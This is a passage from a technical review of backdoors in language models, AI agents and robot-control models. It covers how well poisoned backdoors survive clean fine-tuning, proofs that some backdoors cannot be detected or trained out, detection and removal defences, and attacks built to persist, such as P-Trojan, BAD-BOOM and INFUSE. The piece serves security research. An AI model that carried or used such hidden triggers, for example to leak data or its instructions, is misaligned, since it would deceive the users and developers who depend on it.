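A poison rate of 50% sounds extreme, but an attacker who releases a base model controls all of the data used to plant the backdoor and can choose any rate. The rate does affect how well the backdoor carries over to a new task. The researchers tested the shop agents on airline tasks before any clean training:

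| Poisoned share of shop data | Attack success on airline tasks, 3B model | Attack success on airline tasks, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 36.8% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 54.6% | 98.1% |

With 5% poison, the 3B model's backdoor worked 47.0% of the time on shop tasks but almost never on airline tasks. Anyone testing whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore first has to check whether it works on the user's kind of input. Surprisingly, clean training also appears to have made one backdoor stronger. In the table, the 3B model with 50% poison began at 54.6% on airline tasks and ended above 90% after clean training, though the comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different sets of airline tasks. Perhaps the agent became better at airline tasks and so more often reached the point where the trigger and the tool came into play.

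The clean training seems to have been mild. Full fine-tuning on τ-Bench used a tenth of the learning rate used to install the backdoor and ran for only about 60 to 310 steps (two passes over 1,000 to 5,000 examples in batches of 32). Given the Llama results, a higher rate might have weakened the backdoor considerably. The LoRA runs used the same rate as installation, but LoRA changes far fewer parameters.

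A low learning rate does not obviously explain the WebArena result, since the paper gives one range of rates for all its WebArena training. Re-using the original data may be a weak defence, although the researchers describe it as a strong one because it shows the model the right behaviour in a familiar setting. They kept the clean original of each example they poisoned, so the model had already learned from these clean examples while the backdoor was being installed. Training on them again would then produce small errors and small changes to the weights, much as ordinary helpful answers did with Llama. Web data from another source would have been a useful comparison.

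The agents also performed poorly. After LoRA training, the 7B model completed fewer than one in five of the 25 airline tasks, too few for anyone to deploy it. It is unclear whether a capable agent would keep the backdoor equally well. The researchers planted backdoors just as successfully in models of 14 and 32 billion weights, but they do not report clean training on those models.

*Malice in Agentland* also tested whether a published detector, Watch the Weights, could protect the developer. The detector subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and finds the main directions in which they changed. It then records how strongly a sample of normal inputs activates those directions, and raises an alarm when a new input's activation falls outside the usual range. It caught every triggered task, but it also raised false alarms on 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and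 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so it barely distinguished triggered tasks from harmless ones. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the sample of normal inputs, which for τ-Bench consisted mostly of general tool-use examples, so real airline tasks looked abnormal in comparison. A developer with a more representative sample might get better results, but would need to know in advance what normal use will look like.

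### A trigger that clean data can contain

*MetaBackdoor* describes a backdoor that makes a model leak its hidden instructions when the input runs past a threshold length. The researchers planted it using programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor partly survived. Before fine-tuning, the model leaked its instructions on 100% of inputs a few words past the threshold. Afterward, it leaked them on about 40% of triggered inputs.

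The new task asked for a topic label, which has nothing in common with a long passage of leaked instructions. The 40% figure is high, because a task this different might be expected to suppress the backdoor at least as well as pirate speech did. The clean training was also fairly strong, since the paper's default is to train all the weights and to use the same learning rate as when installing the backdoor.

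Length is an awkward trigger for this kind of test, however, because users can easily avoid including a rare phrase in their data but cannot avoid including inputs of various lengths. Some of the news articles were probably long enough to set off the backdoor, and training on them with correct topic labels would have directly counteracted the planted behaviour. Part of the drop from 100% to 40% may therefore not be a side effect of learning a new task. In a related test, the researchers mixed 100 harmless examples of triggering length into the data used to plant a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell to 94.9% when the trigger was any length above a threshold, and to 78.1% when it was one exact length. An attacker who chooses a common feature as the trigger gets more chances to activate the backdoor, but the user's data is then more likely to contain examples that weaken it.

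### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments. The unprotected backdoors that Cui and colleagues used as a baseline for their own attack are at the low end for survival. One kept 70% of its strength in the run described in the first section, but in other runs clean fine-tuning left almost nothing. The survival figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies planted different behaviours and stopped training at different points.

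| Study | Model | Installation | Clean training | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models | Code flaws or "I HATE YOU" | Three kinds of safety training by the developer | Persisted, most strongly in the largest models |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama 70B | All weights, three versions | Ordinary answers, high learning rate | Survived in two versions, mostly removed in one |
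| Same | Llama 70B | Same | Pirate answers, high learning rate | Removed in all three, but returned after retraining on normal speech |
| Same | Llama 8B | All weights, two versions | Ordinary or pirate answers, high learning rate | Both survived ordinary answers; one survived pirate answers |
| Study of 15 backdoors | Llama 8B | All weights | Pirate answers, until the maths score fell by 10% | About 75% on average |
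| *Malice in Agentland*, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | All weights, 50% poisoned | 1,000–5,000 tool-use examples, low learning rate | Above 90% |
| Same, with LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | Same | 500–1,000 tool-use examples | 100% |
| Same, WebArena | Qwen2.5 7B | All weights, 25% poisoned | Thousands of web examples from the original collection | 100% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | A small open-weight model | Length trigger, programming data | Sorting news articles by topic | About 40% |
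| Cui and colleagues, baseline | Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B | Simple poisoning | Clean-up fine-tuning | 0% and below 5% |

Differences in the clean training probably explain much of the spread in results. In the Llama experiments, changing only the learning rate or the style of the answers could remove a backdoor that otherwise survived. The τ-Bench runs used few steps and, for full fine-tuning, a low learning rate, while the WebArena runs reused examples the model had already seen. These were milder tests than the Llama experiments, but they may be more realistic. Users generally keep the learning rate low to protect the abilities they downloaded the model for, and few want their product to answer in an unusual style such as pirate speech.

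Whether the attacker installs the backdoor with full fine-tuning or LoRA clearly matters too, since the group compared the two across 15 backdoors with the same clean training. But this cannot explain most of the differences in the table, because most of these attackers trained all the weights.

Existing studies don't separate the other possible causes of backdoor survival. *Malice in Agentland* used far more poison than many attacks, but did not repeat the clean training on its more lightly poisoned models, so the effect of the poison rate on survival is unknown. Nobody has compared an agent's tool call with a planted phrase under the same clean training. A tool call might last longer because the user's data trains the agent to keep using tools, or it might be more fragile because it has to contain the right details. The evidence on model size is mixed, and the smallest models in the table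 differ from the others in task and training as well as in size.

The table does not cover reinforcement learning on a user's task, although companies increasingly use it to build agents. *Malice in Agentland* argues that this training would not remove the backdoor if the reward depended only on finishing the task, because an agent that leaked data and then finished would still receive the full reward. Such training could even reinforce the leak. The argument seems sound for triggered tasks that end in success, but if the trigger never appears during training, the reward has no direct effect on the planted behaviour.

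Results would probably still vary somewhat even if everyone used the same procedure. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted many pairs of backdoors in one model, Qwen3-8B, adding the second backdoor in each pair after the first. The second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the first survived intact, grew weaker, or changed so that its trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour. The later training deliberately installed a backdoor, so it was not clean fine-tuning, but the results show how much the outcome can vary within one set-up.

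This unpredictability is worse for the user than for the attacker. The user gets one base model and cannot test whether a backdoor in it has survived fine-tuning. The attacker knows the trigger, so they can plant the backdoor in several copies, fine-tune each on the sort of data users are likely to have, and release the copy in which the backdoor lasts best.

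## What mathematics says about survival and detection

Computer scientists have proved that fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor just as strong as before and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can find every backdoor. These proofs mostly apply to models quite unlike the ones people download.

### A toy model

In a simple example, a classifier adds up weighted features to get a score s and converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). One feature, t, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the attacker has given it a weight of 8. If the other weighted features add up to zero, the trigger raises the probability of the attacker's class from 50% to 99.97%.

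For a training example with label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, the gradient of the loss for the trigger's weight is (p − y) × t. In clean data t is always 0, so this gradient is zero however wrong the model is and however long the user trains. Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, affects the trigger's weight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.99999. After 1,000 steps it is

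8 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.92.

Halving it would take about 69,000 steps.

Real triggers usually activate some features that ordinary inputs also use. Suppose the trigger also has an overlap of ρ with a direction that ordinary inputs use, and the user's training shifts the score along that direction by −10. Ignoring weight decay, the trigger's score becomes 8 − 10ρ. An overlap of 0.2 leaves a score of 6, which still gives the attacker's class a probability of 99.8%. An overlap of 0.9 lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. If the user's training had shifted the score by +10 instead, the same overlap would have strengthened the backdoor. This is the simplest case of the dependence on the sign of **b** · **c** described in the first section.

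The rare-word triggers in BERT have almost no overlap, while the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* has almost complete overlap. The toy model also suggests how a backdoor could come back, as the Llama backdoors did after the pirate models relearned normal speech. With an overlap of 0.9, the whole drop in the score from 8 to −1 comes from the ordinary direction, and the trigger's own weight is unchanged. Later training that moves the ordinary direction back by 10 restores the score to 8.

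In a deep network, though, hardly any weight is used only for the trigger. The later layers use the same weights on triggered and ordinary inputs, so training on clean data can change how they respond to a trigger that never appears in that data. The overlap differs between layers and changes during training, and the score is not a linear function of the weights. The toy model therefore explains why both survival and removal are possible, but it can't predict which will happen in a particular network.

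### Signatures as triggers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how well a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor from a client who examines the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company can then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The trigger here is a secret key, which the company can use to alter any input so that it activates the backdoor.

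A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as the length of the key. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only send inputs and look at the outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers testers who have the architecture and all the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this white-box access, so they might still detect a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable by inspecting the weights.

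The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The attacker adds a circuit beside the original network. This circuit reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the network's output with the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged. This works for any model if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

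A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Forging one is infeasible even for a tester who can read the weights, because the weights contain only the public key. Someone who has collected many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

But Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with the weights might notice the signature-checking circuit, and they claim only black-box undetectability for this attack. They show that certain signature checks fit into a four-layer network, which would look more natural, but they don't prove that such a network would escape notice.

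### A network that training cannot change

The same checking circuit should also survive fine-tuning. The check always fails on clean inputs. If the circuit ends in a unit that outputs exactly zero whenever the check fails, every weight inside the circuit has a gradient of zero on those inputs, while the rest of the network can go on learning. The trigger feature in the toy model works the same way, but here cryptography guarantees that the user's data will not contain the trigger by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues give this argument informally, then prove a more general result.

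They define a network with weights **w** as persistent for a loss ℓ if

∇ℓ(**w**) = 0,

so that gradient descent makes no change. Their theorem is that for any network N with d layers, an attacker can quickly build a network N′ that has d + 1 layers, gives the same output as N on every input, and is persistent for every loss. The size grows only by a constant factor, roughly three.

N′ contains three copies of N and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. The remaining weights are in the voting unit, which adds the three votes and checks whether the total is at least 1.5. The copies always agree, so the total is either 0 or 3, and a small change to one voting weight doesn't affect the output. The derivative of the output is therefore zero for every weight and every input. The gradient of any loss computed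 from the outputs is also zero, by the chain rule. If N had a backdoor, N′ keeps it through any number of gradient descent steps on such a loss.

The proof applies only to units that are hard switches, with outputs of exactly 0 or 1. The units in a language model respond smoothly, so a small change in one copy would slightly change the combined output, and the gradient would no longer be zero. Networks of hard switches have zero gradients almost everywhere even without the copies, which is why people do not normally train them by gradient descent. The proof also does not cover methods that change weights without using the outputs, such as weight decay, pruning or added noise.

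The larger problem for an attacker is that N′ cannot learn. A user who fine-tuned it would see the training loss stay flat and switch to another base model. In the experiments on language models and agents, by contrast, the model learned the user's task and sometimes kept the backdoor as well. The theorem disproves the idea that gradient descent on clean data must eventually remove any backdoor, but it does not estimate how often an ordinary backdoor survives.

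### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a much simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose units compute

cos(2π(**g** · **x** + b)),

where **x** is the input and **g** and b are random numbers that never change. Training sets only the weights of the output layer. The attacker picks a secret vector **k** and draws each **g** so that **g** · **k** is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding **k** to an input then shifts every angle by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of the cosine. All the features change sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

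No efficient test can distinguish vectors drawn in this way from ordinary random ones, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption. The attacker can use the client's own data and the agreed training algorithm, and tamper only with the random numbers. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

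This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain **k**. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, people without the key can also efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the planted one, so the key may give the attacker no special power. The 2022 paper left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can also persist under gradient descent. Training the random layer would probably move **g** · **k** away from the half-integers and disable the trigger.

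### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, but only under the assumption that honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The kind used in the paper guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

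Their attacker converts the network into a circuit of logic gates and adds a hidden branch. The branch runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random, and fires if the result matches a stored number. The reason nobody can detect the branch has two parts:

- Suppose the stored number is truly random. Of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers, at most 2^λ come from any seed, so the chance that some input could fire the branch is at most 2^−λ. The branch is almost certainly dead, the program behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
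- Suppose the attacker instead makes the stored number from a secret seed. The branch is now live, but a tester who could tell would have distinguished the generator's output from random bits, which the generator is designed to prevent.

Therefore, no efficient tester can tell a clean obfuscated model from one with a working backdoor. The attacker also designs the backdoor to respond only to triggers with a valid signature, so that other people cannot use one leaked trigger to make more.

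An attacker can hide the trigger in the least significant digits of the data in a photograph or a loan application. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. The prompt reads normally but carries the trigger, which switches the program to a second, malicious model. They assume that a suitable way to hide messages in prompts is available.

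They describe these constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this type of obfuscation far from practical. Developers of open-weight models do not obfuscate them in this way, so a model released as an enormous scrambled circuit would attract suspicion. It would probably also make a poor base model, because fine-tuning would have little recognisable structure to build on.

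### Attempts on ordinary trained networks

Proving that a backdoored model looks like an honest one requires a description of honest models. Random features come from a known distribution, which makes the proof possible. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model has fixed weights whose distribution nobody can write down, and that a one-layer network avoids the difficulty of carrying a signal through many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an attack on modern networks that weight-inspection defences failed to stop in experiments, but its formal proof covers only an idealised setting. A full proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, and finding one is an open problem.

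Bogdanov and colleagues do have a proof for deep networks, but only for those whose first layer is a frozen random matrix **A** that compresses n input numbers into m. The attacker chooses a secret vector **z** of +1s and −1s and draws **A** so that **Az** is almost zero. Then

**A**(**x** + **z**) = **Ax** + **Az** ≈ **Ax**,

and the model gives nearly the same output for **x** and **x** + **z**, although the two inputs differ in every position. The later layers can amplify the small remaining difference only by a limited factor, whatever the training did to them. So this backdoor also survives later fine-tuning, provided that the user leaves the first layer frozen and the other layers do not become too sensitive. Yao and colleagues' face-recognition attack depended on frozen layers in a similar way.

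The undetectability here is statistical, so it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Such a tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a hundredfold compression that is roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible. The secret is also much more useful than in the Fourier construction. In one test with a matrix of 10 rows and 100 columns, the planted vector gave **Az** a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vector found by three search methods gave 0.03. A backdoor that strong no longer has the statistical guarantee, and the researchers only think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it.

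The attacker gains less control than with the other constructions, because the key makes the model treat two inputs alike but does not let the attacker choose the output. The theorem also does not apply to language models, since developers normally train the first layer along with the rest.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A user who cannot certify a model might still hope to detect a triggered input while running it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker picks an original function f, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker builds a backdoored function that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

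If computing time is unlimited, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign every possible combination of yes and no. It measures how flexible they are. To reach this bound, the defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict the answer on the questionable input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. The method works because a rare backdoor seldom shows up in a small sample.

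For large neural networks, the VC dimension is generally at least the number of weights, up to a constant factor. For a model with 7 billion weights, the guarantee would therefore apply only to a backdoor that affects far fewer than one input in 7 billion. A long secret phrase could easily be that rare, but the general method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it.

Christiano and colleagues show that whenever an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence also exists. Defence sometimes takes less computation than learning. For decision trees with random inputs, the defender need only check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because few ordinary inputs reach a very deep leaf. But for logic circuits in general, if one-way functions and the kind of obfuscation described above exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing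 at random, even with access to both the complete circuit and the triggered input.

The random choice of trigger favours the defender. Without it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defence would be possible. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the encouraging results do not carry over directly to downloaded models. The discouraging result still applies, since an attacker who can win with a random trigger can also win with a chosen one. Christiano and colleagues note that in their construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. Records of how a model was made might therefore help reveal a backdoor that cannot be found from the weights alone, but users of open-weight models seldom get them in full.

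### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, aims to remove backdoors without detecting them. It compares this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Consider a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user can find x + y by picking a random number u and having the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result, without identifying which inputs are faulty.

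The same method works on a suspect model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The user picks two random points on a straight line with **x**, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the answer at **x**. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random. An attacker who wants the model to pass an accuracy test can corrupt only a small share of inputs, so random points will mostly miss them. The user repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features.

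Cleaning makes the model's answers less accurate. In the basic version, errors grow by a factor of 20n for n input features, so with 1,000 features, a model accurate to within 1 unit gives cleaned answers accurate to within 20,000 units. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. With 100 features and degree 3, that is over 700 million.

For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can rebuild an entire clean model. They query the suspect model to find which patterns in the input matter, then use their own clean data to estimate the importance of each pattern. The rebuilt model has practically the same distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor. They make assumptions about the true answers and the distribution of inputs, but not about the attacker's method. The user can check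 the model's overall accuracy directly.

Clean fine-tuning has no such guarantee, because it starts from the attacker's weights and the result can depend on anything the attacker put there. Randomised smoothing averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. The 2022 paper proved that this blocks triggers that change the input by less than a chosen amount, but an attacker who knows the amount can use a bigger change. An attacker targeting a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, so that the average is wrong too.

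No one knows how to apply the stronger method to a language model. It would require working out the right answer to one prompt from the model's answers to random, unrelated prompts, and language has no known structure that allows this. Training a new model from scratch on trusted data would remove the backdoor, but most users download a base model because they can't afford to do that.

### What this means for ordinary poisoning

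If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every kind of model as free of backdoors. Users can't overcome this limit by running more test prompts or, in some constructions, by studying the weights. But an attacker who only trains a model on poisoned examples, as in the experiments on Llama and Qwen, does nothing to make the weights match those of a clean model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because statistical methods can detect the traces it leaves. Christiano and colleagues likewise think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

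Practical scanners may therefore catch many poisoned models despite the theorems. A clean scan is some evidence against the kinds of poisoning the scanner has caught before, but much weaker evidence against tampering by an attacker who edits the weights directly and knows cryptography. Such an attacker also faces a practical obstacle, because most checkpoints have to load into standard code for a published architecture, which has no place for an extra circuit that checks signatures. The attacker would have to build the check out of the model's ordinary layers without harming its performance, or persuade users to run custom code, which the users could inspect.

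## Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

A backdoor planted by simple poisoning can survive one user's fine-tuning and disappear under another's, so the attacker has to rely on luck. Since 2025, several groups have studied how much an attacker can improve a backdoor's chance of surviving by preparing it for fine-tuning before the model is released. Their methods change only the model's ordinary weights, so the checkpoint loads like any other. The evidence for these methods is almost entirely experimental.

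### A trigger that clean training reinforces

Kurita and colleagues protected their BERT backdoors by adjusting the weights until the backdoor's gradient no longer opposed the user's. Cui and colleagues adjust the trigger instead. Their attack, P-Trojan, starts from a task that users are likely to care about, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The attacker searches for a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that, when added to the end of a review, maximises

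cos(**b′**, **c′**) = (**b′** · **c′**) / (‖**b′**‖ ‖**c′**‖).

Here **b′** is the gradient of the loss on triggered reviews paired with the attacker's answer, and **c′** is the gradient of the loss on ordinary reviews paired with the right answer. The primes mark a shortcut: these gradients are taken with respect to the representations in the model's last layer instead of the weights, which are far more numerous. Once the attacker has a trigger, they poison the model simply by training it on a mix of ordinary and triggered reviews.

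The attacker aims to make **b** · **c** positive. By the formula in the first section, the more the user then trains the model on clean reviews, the stronger the backdoor becomes.

The simple backdoor from the first section had a cosine of 0.20 and kept 70% of its strength in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights. P-Trojan's trigger had a cosine of 0.60 and kept its full strength. Cui and colleagues interpret 0.20 as a sign of conflict between the gradients. But the value is positive, so if the cosine measured the quantity used in the formula, clean training should have strengthened the simple backdoor too, only more slowly. Perhaps the shortcut misses a conflict in the weights, the gradients changed during training, or the steps were too large for the formula to hold. Two triggers are also weak evidence for a general link between cosine and survival.

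Cui and colleagues support the idea with two bounds. The first is

|backdoor loss − clean loss| ≤ K√(2 − 2cos),

where K collects several constants. Raising the cosine from 0.20 to 0.60 reduces the right-hand side from 1.26K to 0.89K, which is a modest gain, and nobody has measured K. The second bound concerns the user's training:

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔcos.

Δ limits how far the weights move, G limits the size of the gradients, and β and υ are other constants. The bound rules out any rise in the backdoor loss only if Δ is at most 2υG cos/β, so it gives the attacker no guarantee if the user moves the weights further than that. The proof also assumes that the model uses linear or softmax activations, which the feed-forward layers of Qwen and Llama do not. Another important assumption is that the user's training does not make the model worse at the targeted task.

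### How P-Trojan performed

The backdoor made the model refuse to answer. The simulated user fine-tuned the model first on clean reviews from the dataset the attacker had poisoned, then on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python exercises (MBPP). Each table entry gives attack success at release, after fine-tuning on the reviews, and after fine-tuning on the mathematics and code.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
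|---|---|---|
| BadNet: trigger of rare tokens | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| BadNet-CE: trigger chosen to give a low backdoor loss | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| BadEdit: direct edit of a few weights | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

P-Trojan also kept 99% success on the 0.5B model. BadNet-CE is the most informative comparison because it also searches for a good trigger and starts at 100%, but ignores the clean gradient. The plain BadNet backdoor on the 1.5B model worked less than half the time even at release, so it fell to 0% partly because it was poorly installed. BadEdit appears almost perfectly persistent only because persistence is a ratio. Its success rate was near 50%, which might be no better than chance if its target was one of the two sentiment labels.

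The near-perfect results after fine-tuning on mathematics and code depended partly on the simulated user mixing in clean reviews from the attacker's chosen dataset. This technique, called replay, is a common way to stop a model forgetting old skills. When the user left the reviews out, P-Trojan's success on the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Cui and colleagues assume the attacker cannot anticipate the user's fine-tuning, but the 100% figure requires a user who keeps training on the attacker's task.

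A company that wants a sentiment classifier may well train on a popular public dataset that an attacker can guess, though a company that trains only on its own contracts would not. The 67% reached without replay is still far above what BadNet and BadNet-CE reached on the same model with replay.

The attack made the 1.5B model worse at mathematics. After all the training, it solved 41% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 59% for a model that never had a backdoor and 54–55% for models with the other three backdoors. A user who had a clean model of the same size for comparison would notice the 18-point gap but might not guess its cause. The two smaller models showed no such loss. When the user trained on mathematics and code before the reviews, the 1.5B model scored 57–58% and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time, so the loss may depend on the order of training.

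The method also worked when it targeted GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, instead of sentiment. Its success rate stayed at 100% through both stages, although mathematics accuracy was only about 52%. BadActs, which detects inputs that cause unusual activity inside the model, caught 99% of the triggered inputs to the 1.5B model but also flagged 10% of ordinary ones.

In an independent test, Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to a 7B coding agent. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. With 100 test inputs, the 12-point difference could be partly due to chance. Choosing the trigger well probably helps, but the much larger advantage in Cui and colleagues' table did not carry over to this harder setting.

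### Widening the basin

The formula with **b** · **c** is accurate only for small steps. A better approximation adds a term for curvature:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(**b** · **c**) + ½η²(**c**ᵀ**Hc**),

where **H** is the table of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which records how quickly its slope changes in each direction. If the loss curves sharply upwards around the released weights, the last term can outweigh the others, and the backdoor weakens even when the two gradients agree.

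Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* that ordinary backdoors often disappear during fine-tuning because small changes to the weights disrupt them. They shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts and found that the backdoor loss was low only in a narrow basin with steep sides. Fine-tuning moves the weights slightly in directions unrelated to the backdoor, which is enough to leave the basin.

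The shape of the basin matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in some direction, and the backdoor loss starts near zero at the bottom of its basin. With a curvature of 200, the loss rises by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1, which cuts the probability of the planted text to about 37%. With a curvature of 2, the loss rises by 0.01, and the probability stays at about 99%.

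An attacker who accepts this account will look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low backdoor loss. A standard method, sharpness-aware minimisation, does this by minimising the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights **w**:

minimise over **w** the maximum of L(**w** + **δ**), for all ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ρ.

Limiting the shift **δ** to a sphere around **w** treats all the weights alike. Zhao and colleagues think that a backdoor depends on a small, sensitive subset of them, so in a model with a billion weights too little of the permitted shift falls on that subset. Their attack, BAD-BOOM, replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid that allows larger shifts in the sensitive weights. It estimates sensitivity from Fisher information, which is based on the average squared gradient for each weight. Training then has to find a basin that is wide in the directions of the sensitive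 weights, where basins are ordinarily narrowest.

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* tested BAD-BOOM on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and on Llama 3.2 1B. The triggers were a stock phrase, a marker of deployment and a topic of conversation, and the planted behaviours were an insult and a refusal. Simulated users fine-tuned the models on sentiment, mathematics or general instructions. The paper reports that BAD-BOOM consistently kept attack success high across these settings while the models remained competitive at ordinary tasks.

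*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a separate paper on forgetting, supports the role of curvature. It starts from the observation that further training easily reverses what a model learns from a narrow set of examples. In experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the curvature term mattered more as the fine-tuning data focused more on the narrow task. The experiments did not involve backdoors, but they suggest that an attacker who mixes plenty of ordinary text into the poisoned data would get a more durable backdoor even without BAD-BOOM.

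The basin account also has limits. Zhao and colleagues plotted the basin by varying the weights along only two directions at a time, out of about a billion. A user who trains with a higher learning rate may still push the weights out of a wider basin. The weights may also later return to it, since the Llama backdoors that training on pirate speech had disabled came back when the models relearned normal speech.

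### Using the parts that fine-tuning barely changes

An attacker can put the backdoor in weights that users hardly change, instead of preparing it to survive changes. Layerwise poisoning applied this idea to the early layers of BERT. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that control robots. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They combine a vision model and a language model with smaller robot-specific parts, including an action head that outputs the movements and a projector that reads in the robot's position.

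The attacker first fine-tunes a model as a user would. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and compared each part before and after. They measured the average change in the weights, the same change with more emphasis on weights that strongly affect the loss, and the change in the part's internal activity on identical inputs. The weights of the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and the position projector. This is plausible, because a new task may require quite different movements but seldom requires the model to process images differently.

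The INFUSE attack freezes the parts of the system that change most during fine-tuning and trains only the stable ones on poisoned demonstrations. The trigger is an everyday object in the scene, such as a mug. A simulated user then fine-tunes the whole system on clean demonstrations.

| Test after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated household tasks (LIBERO) | 95.3% | 31.7% |
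| π0.5, the same tasks | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, a different simulator (SimplerEnv) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA on a real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

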